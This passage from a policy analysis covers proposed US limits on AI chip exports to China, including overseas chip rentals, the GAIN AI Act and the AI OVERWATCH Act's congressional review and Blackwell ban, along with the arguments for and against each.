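Renters would still write software for American chips, so renting would preserve much of the lock-in to CUDA. But the ban on frontier training would turn away the leading Chinese developers, whose dependence Washington values most. Without that ban, those who want to deny China advanced chips would object that a developer can copy a trained model to China before anyone cuts off its access.

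A developer could also divide a large training run among accounts with competing cloud companies. To catch this, officials would need to know who ultimately owns each customer and combine the companies' records. Supporters of selling the chips would object that renting leaves Huawei to supply the data centres inside China. Beijing may also not want sensitive work done on computers that Washington can monitor.

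Policy has since moved against renting. The SCALE Act would count rented chips towards its cap, and BIS restricted overseas rentals in November 2026.

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would base export decisions on American demand instead of China's abilities. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a chipmaker applying for an export licence would have to certify that it had first offered the chips to American buyers, had no backlog of American orders and didn't expect the export to create one. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* adds that the company couldn't offer foreign buyers a better price, but could still export chips that Americans didn't want.

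The Senate included the measure in its annual defence bill, which it passed 77–20 in October 2025, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it. Negotiators removed it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam. Moolenaar introduced a House version on 31 October 2025, and Legisletter's *AI regulation* lists no action on it since. BIS adopted part of the idea in the supply conditions of its January 2026 rule on the H200.

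This rule is easier to run than a compute cap because the data are in the chipmakers' order books. But orders can be hard to interpret. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that a backlog can develop for reasons outside a chipmaker's control, and that having to disclose planned sales would help foreign competitors negotiate against American companies. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill even covers older chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules.

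A supporter of denial would object that the bill restricts exports tightly during a shortage and hardly at all during a glut, although a chip is equally useful to the Chinese military either way. The bill might have let Nvidia export its stock of H200s, because most American buyers had moved on to Blackwell.

### Review by Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would set a fixed ceiling and add a political check on sales below it. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill, and the committee approved it 42–2 on 21 January 2026. Khawam describes how the version the committee approved would work.

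The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing sales of chips such as the H200 and MI325X to China or another adversary country. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. Officials would have to refuse licences for anything more powerful, including the best Blackwell chips, and the president could not waive the ban. They would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower tier's processing thresholds, so Nvidia couldn't design a new chip just below the upper limit.

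The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead. Sacks publicly agreed with a post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority.

The review copies the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s. None has stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. Someone who wants chip sales denied could therefore object that Congress would almost never block H200s. Khawam argues that the arms-sales law works mainly through private consultation, in which senior members of Congress can delay a sale before the formal notice. Such consultation depends on goodwill, and he doubts there would be any between Congress and an administration that opposes the bill.

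Supporters of selling the chips would object to the delay and the flat ban. Khawam also has doubts about the ban. He thinks Congress could review sales of the most powerful chips as well, because a ban written into law may outlast the reasons for it.

Senators introduced their own version on 30 April, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that by July members of Congress were trying to attach it to the next defence bill along with two other measures, and that Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains. The other two were the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML. The SCALE Act was not included.

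On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the three chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed to be included in the defence bill. Negotiators had not released the bill by 4 December, and Congress still had to pass it. Negotiators could still remove the measures, as they had removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. If the measures stayed in, Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop them.

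According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would now bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and keep the 30-day review for other advanced chips. It would also cover Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. If the act became law in January 2027, the Blackwell ban would last until at least the middle of 2028. Huawei plans to surpass the H200 at the end of 2027. If it does, Nvidia could have no chip to sell in China that matches Huawei's best during the last six months of the ban.
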